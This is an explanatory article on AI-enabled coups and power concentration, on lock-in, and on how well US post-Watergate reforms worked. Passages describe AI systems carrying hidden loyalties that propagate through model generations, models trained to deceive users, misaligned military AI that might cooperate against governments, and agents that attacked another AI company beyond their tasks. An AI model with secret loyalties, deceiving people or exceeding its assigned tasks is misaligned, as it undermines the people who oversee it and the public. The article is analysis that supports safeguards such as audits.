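# Reactive and anticipatory institutional adaptation to AI-enabled power grabs

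## What are reactive and anticipatory adaptation, and what is an AI-enabled power grab?

In institutional adaptation, a society changes its laws and public bodies to deal with a danger. An institution is a lasting set of rules and the people who apply them, such as a supreme court, a parliament, an electoral commission or a free press. A single rule, such as a limit on presidential terms, is also an institution. Institutions restrain a government only as long as people keep applying the rules.

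Reactive adaptation means changing laws and institutions after an abuse has happened and become known, while anticipatory adaptation means changing them before the abuse occurs. Democracies have mostly relied on reactive adaptation. The standard example is the set of American laws on campaign money and domestic surveillance that followed the Watergate scandal in the 1970s. A constitution that splits command of the army between two offices before any general has abused that power is anticipatory. Some changes are both, as when a parliament sees a practice harm a neighbouring country and outlaws it to prevent the same abuse at home.

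Advanced AI has made this old distinction a subject of active dispute. Some researchers think that a small group could use AI to seize a state so thoroughly that nobody would be left to repair its institutions. The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought. Sceptics of early rules doubt that anyone can write good laws against something nobody has seen.

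### The reform cycle

Reactive adaptation needs five steps, which make up the reform cycle. Suppose a president tells the tax office to audit everyone who donates to the opposition.

| Step | In the example | What must survive for it to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | The tax office carries out the order | The rest of the state: the abuse has to be partial |
| Exposure | An inspector takes the files to a newspaper | Records, insiders willing to talk, a press that can print without permission |
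| Judgement | A court or a parliamentary inquiry finds the audits unlawful | Judges, legislators or voters who do not depend on the president |
| Reform | Parliament bars presidents from ordering audits | A majority able to legislate against the president's wishes, or an election the president can lose |
| Enforcement | A later president tries again and the tax office refuses | Officials who put the law above their chief, and prosecutors for those who do not |

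Each step depends on the one before, so the whole cycle is much less reliable than any single step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the abuse has an 80% chance of happening once the previous step has happened. An abuse then leads to an enforced reform only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A leader who packs the courts and buys up the television stations lowers several of those chances at once.

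The cycle also depends on people low in the hierarchy. The inspector who leaks the files and the official who refuses the next order may have no formal power over the president, but the president cannot audit thousands of donors without people like them.

### Coups, self-coups and slow takeovers

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure or extension of political power, by force or by dismantling checks from within. Whether the reform cycle can start depends heavily on how abruptly the power grab happens and who carries it out.

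In a military coup, officers use the army to replace the government. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how this works, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the rest to do. The plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, occupy a few famous buildings and rely on everyone else's silence to make the claim believable. On this account, a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest have no safe way of finding out that they all disapprove. By Forethought's count, there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies hardly ever have one. Plotters also need cooperation to stay in power. Davidson mentions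 a military government in Ghana that faced such wide discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

A self-coup is a power grab in which a leader already in office suspends or overrides the other branches of government. It happens on an identifiable date, usually by decree. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, carried one out in April 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's support.

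An elected leader can also remove the checks gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law to move power into the executive. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He also cites Hungary. There may be no particular day on which democracy ends, and power can shift back and forth during the process. In Venezuela, opponents at one point had the head of state locked up, but he came back and won re-election.

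Davidson calls this gradual process an "executive coup" and accepts "self-coup" as another name for it. The reform cycle depends on whether a takeover is gradual or sudden, because a sudden act such as closing a parliament openly reveals the power grab. A gradual takeover gives journalists no single event to expose, since each step may be lawful on its own, and by the time the pattern is clear, the court that would have judged it may have new judges. The two can also be combined, as when a leader who has removed most of the checks quietly dissolves the last one by decree.

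### What AI would change

An AI-enabled power grab is one in which people seize power by using AI to do work that once needed many willing human helpers. This differs from a scenario in which AI systems take power for themselves. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an extreme case in which a small group could seize a government with no human assistance.

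Human helpers restrain a leader even when they never openly rebel. Davidson points out in the interview that someone attempting an executive coup today has to offer supporters a plausible ideology and justify each move. In the United States, they would also get little help from soldiers, who are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need to persuade them.

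An actor who seizes one government does not yet control everything. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" only for cases that meet three conditions: AI lets a few actors acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. A power grab can happen without the last condition, which others call lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to reverse.

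One of the three risk factors in Forethought's report is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Human subordinates can change their minds about following a leader, but a developer could make an AI system that does the same job and always obeys one person. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make government and military systems follow the law. But even leaders with no plan to seize power have everyday reasons to want obedient systems. In one of the report's scenarios, officials facing a foreign rival hurriedly buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Civilian systems could matter too, because governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Cheap, loyal AI labour would let a leader enforce every minor rule against opponents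 while ignoring violations by friends.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A system might appear to serve the army or a ministry while working for someone else. The report's main concern is the head of a leading AI company. Once AI systems do the company's research, the executive could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then build it into the next, until a system with that loyalty was used in military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that deceive users about their intentions, though in 2025 this deception was crude and easy to find, and getting it into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. Doing so gets easier as fewer humans watch the development work. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for a tenth of the systems to secretly back the plotter if the rest did nothing in a confused constitutional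 crisis.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful systems. Rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier, automated research could widen the leader's lead, and a government might merge the projects that remain. Inside a project, executives or senior officials could cite security or productivity to reserve the unrestricted version for themselves, leaving employees and the public with weaker ones. Anyone with sole access to such systems could use them to plan a campaign against the courts, find gaps in the constitution, run propaganda or hack computers, and opponents would have nothing comparable. Exclusive access is dangerous even before AI is at work inside important institutions, whereas open and hidden loyalties matter only after that. It also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to create, since an executive with the best research systems could plant a loyalty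 that outside auditors, working with weaker tools, would miss. The report's recommended safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

The report discusses AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it was written. This AI would surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other fields useful for seizing power, and could also run robots able to replace soldiers. The report calls it plausible that such AI will arrive within five or ten years, but notes that experts disagree widely.

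By the end of 2026, AI systems were improving fast but were still well short of that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours,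 up from 23% in March. The tasks AI can complete are much shorter when it has to be more reliable. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on work that takes a person about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. AI's judgement also lags. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

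### The disagreement

The argument for acting first is that a response after the abuse may come too late. Forethought wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. It thinks that could happen quickly, because AI that automates its own development might acquire the dangerous skills at roughly the same time. A power grab could also remove the judges, reporters and officials needed for the rest of the reform cycle. Early agreement may also be easier to reach, since even powerful people have reason to bind one another while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. Some of the resulting rules would be hard for one person to undo. 80,000 Hours grants that society might adjust on its own but sees a real risk that it will not have time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an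 OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" that within six months either a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine describes such an early date as an outlier; most of those who share his worry expect such risks in a few years.

The argument for reacting is that institutions learn from cases. Legislators who have lived through the tax-audit scandal know which office gave way, which order it obeyed and which gap in the law allowed it. Legislators with only a scenario have to guess, and a wrong guess still wastes money and restricts freedom. The report itself acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work and warns that overcautious ones could greatly reduce productivity. The feared concentration of power is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours itself notes that competition might put strong models in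 many hands and let laggards catch up, and that badly executed efforts to prevent it could backfire. Officeholders will also administer any new rule, and an official with the power to inspect AI companies or cut off dangerous users might use that power against political rivals. If Naam's figures are right, there may well be time to see smaller abuses first and write the law from evidence.

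## Could a successful seizure leave no institution able to undo it?

The main reason to act early is that nobody may be able to undo an AI-enabled power grab once it has succeeded.

1. Rulers have depended on the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers, officials and taxpayers.
2. AI could remove that dependence.
3. The events that have brought regimes down (mutinies, strikes, splits in the elite, failed successions and defeats abroad) would then become rarer or less effective.
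4. Learning after the event may therefore be impossible, because nobody with the power to apply the lesson would remain.

History supports the claim about cooperation fairly well. The claims about AI are forecasts, and the conclusion also depends on what happens in the rest of the world.

### Rulers and the people they need

Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) argues that holding political power means holding a monopoly on legitimate force. In Ball's account, that monopoly has always consisted of soldiers and police, backed by a large bureaucracy and funded by taxes on people's wages and output. All these people had to cooperate, and Ball cites David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. The essay launched a blog by Ball's Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, though he writes that the views are his own.

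The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers", meaning written limits on power, would hold back an ambitious government. Ball concludes that people can lose their say while the constitution stays in force and elections go ahead on schedule, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with a statute. A law that relies on soldiers to refuse illegal orders offers little protection once there are no soldiers, even if parliament passed it well in advance. Ball wants a balance in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest, but he rejects the most radical decentralisation because it could let any malicious individual harm millions.

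His account of the past needs qualifying, because rulers have never needed the consent of most people, only the cooperation of enough of the right ones. They have most easily done without taxpayers. Teodoro Obiang, for example, seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, and oil has paid for his government since the 1990s. Political scientists disagree about how much such income protects a ruler. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over time and found that growing oil income did not make them more authoritarian. So data centres that replaced the tax base might not be enough to free a ruler from depending on other people, and replacing soldiers and officials would matter more.

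### What AI would have to replace

Ball thinks that autonomous systems may soon let states use force without the cooperation of soldiers or police, and that software could run much of the bureaucracy. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a government can lock up a worker but cannot take the worker's labour and use it. AI labour has no such protection, and its owner can add more copies by buying more computing power. Hadshar expects AI workforces to grow far beyond the size at which human organisations become inefficient.

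She is talking about future systems. She says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, of the kind that has happened before.

Today's AI systems reduce the number of helpers a government needs, but it still needs some. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a preprint by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, who studied six AI systems used for mass surveillance, predictive policing or the manipulation of information. Some operate in democracies and others under authoritarian governments. The researchers argue that such systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

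A ruler would not need to replace everyone with AI. Suppose AI cut the staff of a secret police from 100,000 to 2,000. The ruler could recruit all 2,000 from his home region, pay them lavishly and have each of them watched. But partial automation would also make him depend on new people. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and chips that few countries can make. The technicians who keep them running would each have more bargaining power than a conscript, at least until machines could do their jobs too. Ruling without any human help would require a far more automated economy than any in 2026.

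### How regimes fall

AI would not affect every route out of dictatorship equally.

| Cause of the fall | Example | What capable, obedient AI would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutiny | Portuguese officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974 | Robot forces would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse | Sabotage, hacking, and commanders of any human units |
| Strikes | Oil workers crippled the Shah of Iran's government in 1978 | AI could do the strikers' work | Strikes in jobs that machines cannot yet do |
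| Elite split | Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 | A ruler would need fewer allies and could watch them more closely | Quarrels among the few people who control the AI |
| Succession | Spain became a democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975 | AI could go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions | Disputes over who may give the AI new ones |
| Defeat abroad | Argentina's junta gave way after losing the Falklands War in 1982 | Little, unless the regime's AI were far better than its rivals' | Most of the danger to the regime |

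Mutinies and strikes work because people withdraw their cooperation, so machines loyal to the regime would weaken them most. Such machines would do least to prevent defeat abroad, which depends on foreigners the regime does not control. Elite splits are somewhere in between, since even a very small ruling group can quarrel.

A state can also stay damaged after its ruler is gone. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) describes Zimbabwe after the coup that ended Mugabe's 37 years in power. In July 2026 his successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, signed a constitutional amendment that lengthened presidential and parliamentary terms from five years to seven and moved the next general election from 2028 to 2030.

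### Lock-in

Even the most secure dictators die, and their heirs may want something else. Writers on lock-in ask whether AI could remove this limit on their power. *What is lock-in* includes a strict definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in when an AI singleton holds them and they do not change. "Singleton" is Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

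The idea of lock-in was not developed in detail at first. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman then wrote a much fuller treatment, *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed statement of someone's goals without the drift that affects human traditions. In its account, AI systems that understand those goals can then interpret and enforce them, and operators can keep copies of these systems,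 compare them and restore any that change. The paper concludes that an institution staffed by such systems could probably pursue its founding goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if no outside power were able to destroy it.

That claim is about what would be technically feasible, not whether anyone will want to freeze their goals or manage to do so. It assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its operators intend. It also requires a dominant power, so it would not apply to a president who used AI to seize one country while several other countries had AI just as good.

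### Whether anyone could learn from it

In an ordinary reform cycle, the country that suffered the abuse also learns from it. After an irreversible seizure, only other countries could. If an AI-enabled self-coup succeeded in one middle-sized country, every other parliament could study a real case, including the gap in the law that made it possible. Learning would become impossible everywhere only if the first seizure spread to the whole world or if other seizures followed before anyone could respond.

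In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it likely that advanced AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Human institutions would not speed up to match. To illustrate the problem, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within a day would have been quite different and much riskier. In a more ordinary case, the US Food and Drug Administration met about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it had to give 15 days' public notice.

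Some opportunities may also close before any seizure. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons. Early decisions about who controls AI set precedents for later ones. New institutions take years to build, so work on them has to start before anyone needs them. And agreement gets harder once people know who is ahead and lose what philosophers call the veil of ignorance, since a company with a two-year lead has much less to gain from sharing power than one in a close race. These points support early action even if dictatorships remain reversible, because they concern the loss of easier remedies rather than all remedies. They do not establish which rules a legislature should write.

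### The 23% estimate

The most explicit forecast is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by LessWrong forum user nonplus (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November. It estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that alignment is solved.

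The author estimates the probability of several routes to that outcome. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. The author rates these as less likely mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

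The numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates about smaller questions. The author says the ranges are wide for this reason. Breaking a big guess into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no data, and there are no past superintelligence transitions to check the inputs against.

The figure measures control of the future, so it is not the chance of an AI-enabled coup; a dictator who took one country and fell 20 years later would not count. Nor is it the chance that a successful coup would become permanent. It leaves out worlds where AI systems escape human control and does not directly apply to worlds where superintelligence never arrives. The other 77% also includes bad outcomes, such as rule by a group of 40 people, which falls outside the definition. The estimate is useful as a ranking of dangers by someone who has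 thought through the obstacles to each, and it places heads of government well above company executives.

### How long autocracies last

Past dictatorships give a baseline for how reversible a seizure is when rulers still need people. Barbara Geddes found in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. But the Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

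Geddes later worked with Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz on a larger dataset. Their *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. In about half of all the regime changes it records, one autocracy replaced another.

Declines in democracy that start in more democratic conditions have been reversed more often. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that scores countries on democracy, uses the term "U-turn" for a period of autocratisation that soon gives way to democratisation. In *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem counted 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023. About 52% of all autocratisation episodes became U-turns, and 73% did in the most recent 30 years. Nine in ten U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it. Brazil and Zambia are recent examples.

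These figures seem hard to square with the global trend. According to The Irish Times' *We must not underestimate the peril for democracy* (2026), V-Dem found that the share of people living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025. It adds that the democratic declines in Russia, India, Turkey and Hungary had not been reversed by March 2026. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies.

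Part of the explanation is that a count of episodes gives the Maldives the same weight as India, and a shallow decline that voters quickly stopped the same weight as a deep one. Many U-turns happened while elections still worked well enough for the government to lose. In Zambia, for example, the opposition candidate Hakainde Hichilema beat the sitting president in 2021, and the president left office. The 73% figure is therefore good evidence that countries can recover from early damage, but much weaker evidence about recovery after a ruler has consolidated power.

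These data can't show what would happen if AI replaced the ruler's helpers, because every regime in them relied on people. If the irreversibility argument is right, future regimes will not follow this pattern. But anyone who says a seizure would be permanent still has to explain why the causes that ended most twentieth-century dictatorships would all stop working.

### Hard to reverse or impossible to reverse

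A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average, and one with a 1% chance lasts 100. Neither is permanent, though someone living under the second may never see it end. A seizure becomes hard to reverse if AI weakens domestic mutinies and strikes. It would become impossible to reverse only if the regime were also safe from foreign powers, its inner circle held together across generations, and its AI stayed reliable. The usual objections to the irreversibility argument are much stronger against the claim that reversal is impossible than against the claim that it is hard.

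Rival states are the clearest example of institutions that could survive a seizure of power in one country. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. As long as no country or company pulls far ahead, no single group can take over the world, and free countries can shelter exiles and keep a record of what happened. They may still do little for people living under the regime, as North Korea shows. Cotra also doubts that rivalry will remain protective. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could make the balance between rivals far more precarious. Militaries on all sides could come to depend wholly on AI systems trained in similar ways, and if those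 systems were badly misaligned, they might cooperate against the governments that use them.

Regime insiders have historically been a bigger threat to dictators than outsiders. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. AI would not stop members of a small ruling group from fighting over who controls it. However, a coup by insiders usually leaves the regime in power, as Zimbabwe's did. Internal rivalry therefore makes any one person's rule less likely to be permanent, but it does much less to restore courts and elections.

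Unreliable AI is a serious problem for a would-be dictator, because the machines that replace soldiers might also disobey, and in stranger ways. Ball cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, as evidence that agents can act beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries. This risk might deter a plotter, or make the attempt fail if the plotter overlooked it. But if a ruler dismisses the army and then loses control of the AI that replaced it, that does not return power to anyone. The 23% estimate and the case for million-year lock-in both exclude this problem because they assume that alignment is solved.

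The remaining objection is that power may shift slowly, leaving plenty of time to respond. Hadshar thinks slow shifts matter at least as much as sudden ones. In a scenario she describes to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Few people have jobs, so voters back whoever offers the best state handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Her main worry is that society will become less able to understand what is happening, either because change is so fast or because powerful people deliberately create confusion.

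Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without anyone plotting it. They say states and economies have served human interests because they needed human participation. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care about its citizens, and companies that gained from automation would use their money to influence both the state and public opinion. Each change would make the others harder to resist. They think the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

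That argument is theoretical, and nobody has observed the full process. Even if it is right, a slow decline would give courts, legislatures and voters many chances to intervene before they lost the power to, and the U-turn record suggests that they often do. In Zambia, though, voters could see what their government had done, and the candidate they chose could take office. A gradual AI-enabled takeover could weaken voters' understanding of their government's actions years before it interfered with the vote count.

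## How well did the reforms after Watergate and the Church Committee work?

The United States in the 1970s provides the best evidence that reactive adaptation can work. Its intelligence agencies had broken the law for years and a president had obstructed justice, yet the courts, Congress and the press exposed both and changed the law. Many of their reforms remain in place, but several of the laws have since lost much of their force for reasons unrelated to AI.

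### How the abuses came out

In August 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a series of secret operations to disrupt domestic political groups. It first targeted the Communist Party and later added the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights and Black nationalist organisations, and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters meant to break up marriages, pressed employers to fire people and spread false rumours that loyal members were informers. Senate investigators later counted 2,370 such actions that headquarters had approved. In 1964 the bureau mailed Martin Luther King a tape recorded by hidden microphones in his hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

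The public learned of COINTELPRO because of a burglary. On 8 March 1971 eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took more than 1,000 documents and posted copies to newspapers and politicians. The attorney general asked editors not to publish them, but The Washington Post did on 24 March. One of the stolen pages carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, shut the programme down in April because he feared further leaks. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued to find out what the word meant and obtained the first explanatory files in December 1973.

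In June 1972 police caught five men burgling the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign had paid for the operation, and Nixon helped to cover it up. In July 1973 Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, told Senate investigators that Nixon secretly taped his conversations. The special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, demanded the tapes, and in October Nixon ordered his dismissal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order, so the Justice Department's third-ranking official fired Cox. In July 1974 all eight Supreme Court justices who took part in the case, including three Nixon had appointed, ruled that he had to hand over the tapes. He did so, and one recording showed him approving a plan to have the CIA block the FBI's investigation. He resigned on 9 August.

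On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied illegally on the antiwar movement and kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82–4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, interviewed some 800 people and reviewed about 110,000 documents before it finished in 1976. Its reports described COINTELPRO in detail, along with CIA plots to kill foreign leaders and a 30-year arrangement under which telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams.

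### What Congress changed

The Impoundment Control Act (1974) responded to Nixon's repeated refusal to spend funds that Congress had approved, a practice called impoundment. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that, under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending asks Congress to agree and may freeze the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not pass a bill approving the cancellation in that time, the president has to release the money. If the president does not, the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can sue.

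The Privacy Act (1974) lets people see and correct the files federal agencies hold on them. It also forbids agencies from recording how citizens use their free-speech rights, except for law enforcement or where a statute allows it. The Act was partly anticipatory, since it drew on a 1973 report by a government advisory committee about what computerised files would soon make possible.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Until then a few senior members had overseen the CIA informally and asked few questions.

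Congress passed three more statutes in October 1978. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires agencies that want to wiretap someone inside the country for intelligence purposes to persuade a judge on a secret court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. The Inspector General Act put independent auditors in 12 departments and agencies and required them to report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Ethics in Government Act made senior officials publish their finances. In response to the firing of Cox, it also had a panel of judges appoint the prosecutor in cases against senior officials and let the attorney general dismiss that prosecutor only for good cause.

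The delays below are rounded to the nearest year.

| Reform | Abuse it answered, and when that began | When the public learned of it | Years from first abuse | Years from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impoundment Control Act, July 1974 | Nixon withholds clean-water money, 1972 | 1972 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy Act, December 1974 | Army files on protesters, about 1965 | 1970 | 9 | 5 |
| Senate intelligence committee, May 1976 | COINTELPRO, 1956 | 1971 | 20 | 5 |
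| FISA, October 1978 | COINTELPRO and related spying, 1956 | 1971 | 22 | 8 |
| Inspector General Act, October 1978 | Watergate, 1972 | 1972 | 6 | 6 |
| Ethics in Government Act, October 1978 | Firing of Cox, 1973 | 1973 | 5 | 5 |

The starting dates involve some judgement. Franklin Roosevelt authorised national-security wiretaps without warrants in 1940, and counting from then would make FISA 38 years late. Fraud in federal spending programmes also helped bring about the Inspector General Act. But the pattern does not depend on these choices. Once Congress knew about an abuse, it took two to eight years to act, while COINTELPRO stayed hidden for almost 15 years. Secrecy caused most of the delay in the worst case, and faster legislators could not have shortened that part.

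The long inquiries did produce well-aimed laws. In 1955, probably nobody would have designed a court for intelligence wiretaps or guessed that a president would fire the man investigating him. But the punishments were light. The best-known convictions over the FBI's methods were those of Edward Miller and Mark Felt, who revealed in 2005 that he had been "Deep Throat", the secret source for the Washington Post's Watergate reporters. The two senior officials had approved illegal break-ins at the homes of radicals' friends and relatives. A jury found them guilty in 1980, and Ronald Reagan pardoned them the next year.

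### Surveillance since 1978

Nothing on the scale of COINTELPRO has come to light since the reforms. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because COINTELPRO itself stayed secret for years.

FISA's largest failure began in October 2001, when George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without going to the FISA court. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Congress responded in 2008 by legalising much of the programme, in what is now Section 702 of FISA, with looser court supervision than FISA had originally required. It also shielded the telephone companies involved from lawsuits.

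In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of nearly all domestic telephone calls. This time the oversight institutions created in the 1970s had taken part. The FISA court had been approving the collection since 2006 under a secret reading of the Patriot Act, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. In March 2013 Ron Wyden, a senator on one of those committees, had asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly", and secrecy rules kept Wyden from contradicting him.

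The response that followed reflects better on reactive adaptation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the collection. In June, Congress passed a law that ended it and allowed outside lawyers to argue before the FISA court, which had normally heard only from the government. The law came just under 14 years after the programme started and two years after Snowden's disclosures.

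The court still sits, but its strictness is hard to judge. It turned down 11 of roughly 34,000 requests in its first 33 years, though refusals alone understate what it does. Its presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that it had required substantive changes to about 24% of the requests in one three-month period. But judges can check only what the government tells them. Inspectors general, another of the 1978 reforms, helped expose this weakness. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

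The intelligence committees have a similarly mixed history. Reagan's officials hid arms sales to Iran from them for most of 1986. But in 2014 the Senate committee published a damning account of the CIA's torture of prisoners. CIA staff had improperly searched the committee's computer files during the inquiry. The Privacy Act is still in force, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that people can't claim damages under it for purely emotional harm. In June 2025 the Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

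### Control of spending

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a student visa, the Supreme Court removed part of the reforms' design. It struck down the "legislative veto", which let one or both houses of Congress cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that contained one. One allowed either house to stop a president from delaying spending, and another allowed both houses together to end a national emergency. Congress rewrote the spending rule in 1987, but it now generally has to pass a bill to overrule a president, and if he vetoes the bill it needs two-thirds of each house.

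The Impoundment Control Act also has a gap. As the Cato Institute points out, the text does not cover a president who asks to cancel funds with fewer than 45 days of session left in the budget year. If Congress does nothing, the money stays frozen until the authority to spend it expires, so the funds are canceled even though congressional inaction is supposed to release them.

Trump used this manoeuvre, called a pocket rescission, in 2025 to withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Supreme Court let the cancellation stand. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, the Court held at an early stage that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue, and it never decided whether the tactic was legal. Trump used it again on 25 September 2026 to withhold about $810 million, mostly for domestic programmes. According to Boston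 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, the budget year had five days left and the House was away until after the November elections. GAO told Congress within days that the move was illegal.

The Act still works in part, since Congress approved about $9 billion of cancellations through the normal procedure in 2025. The gap also has a simple remedy. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed requiring the White House to release money at least 90 days before it expires. Before the 2026 cancellation, Republican leaders had rejected a proposal to ban such requests in the last quarter of the year. Susan Collins, the senior Republican on spending in the Senate, called the cancellation a clear violation of the law. Experts had discussed the loophole for decades, and by the autumn of 2026 everyone involved had seen it work twice,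 yet Congress did not act on this evidence, which is the kind that reactive adaptation relies on.

### Prosecutors, inspectors and the power to fire

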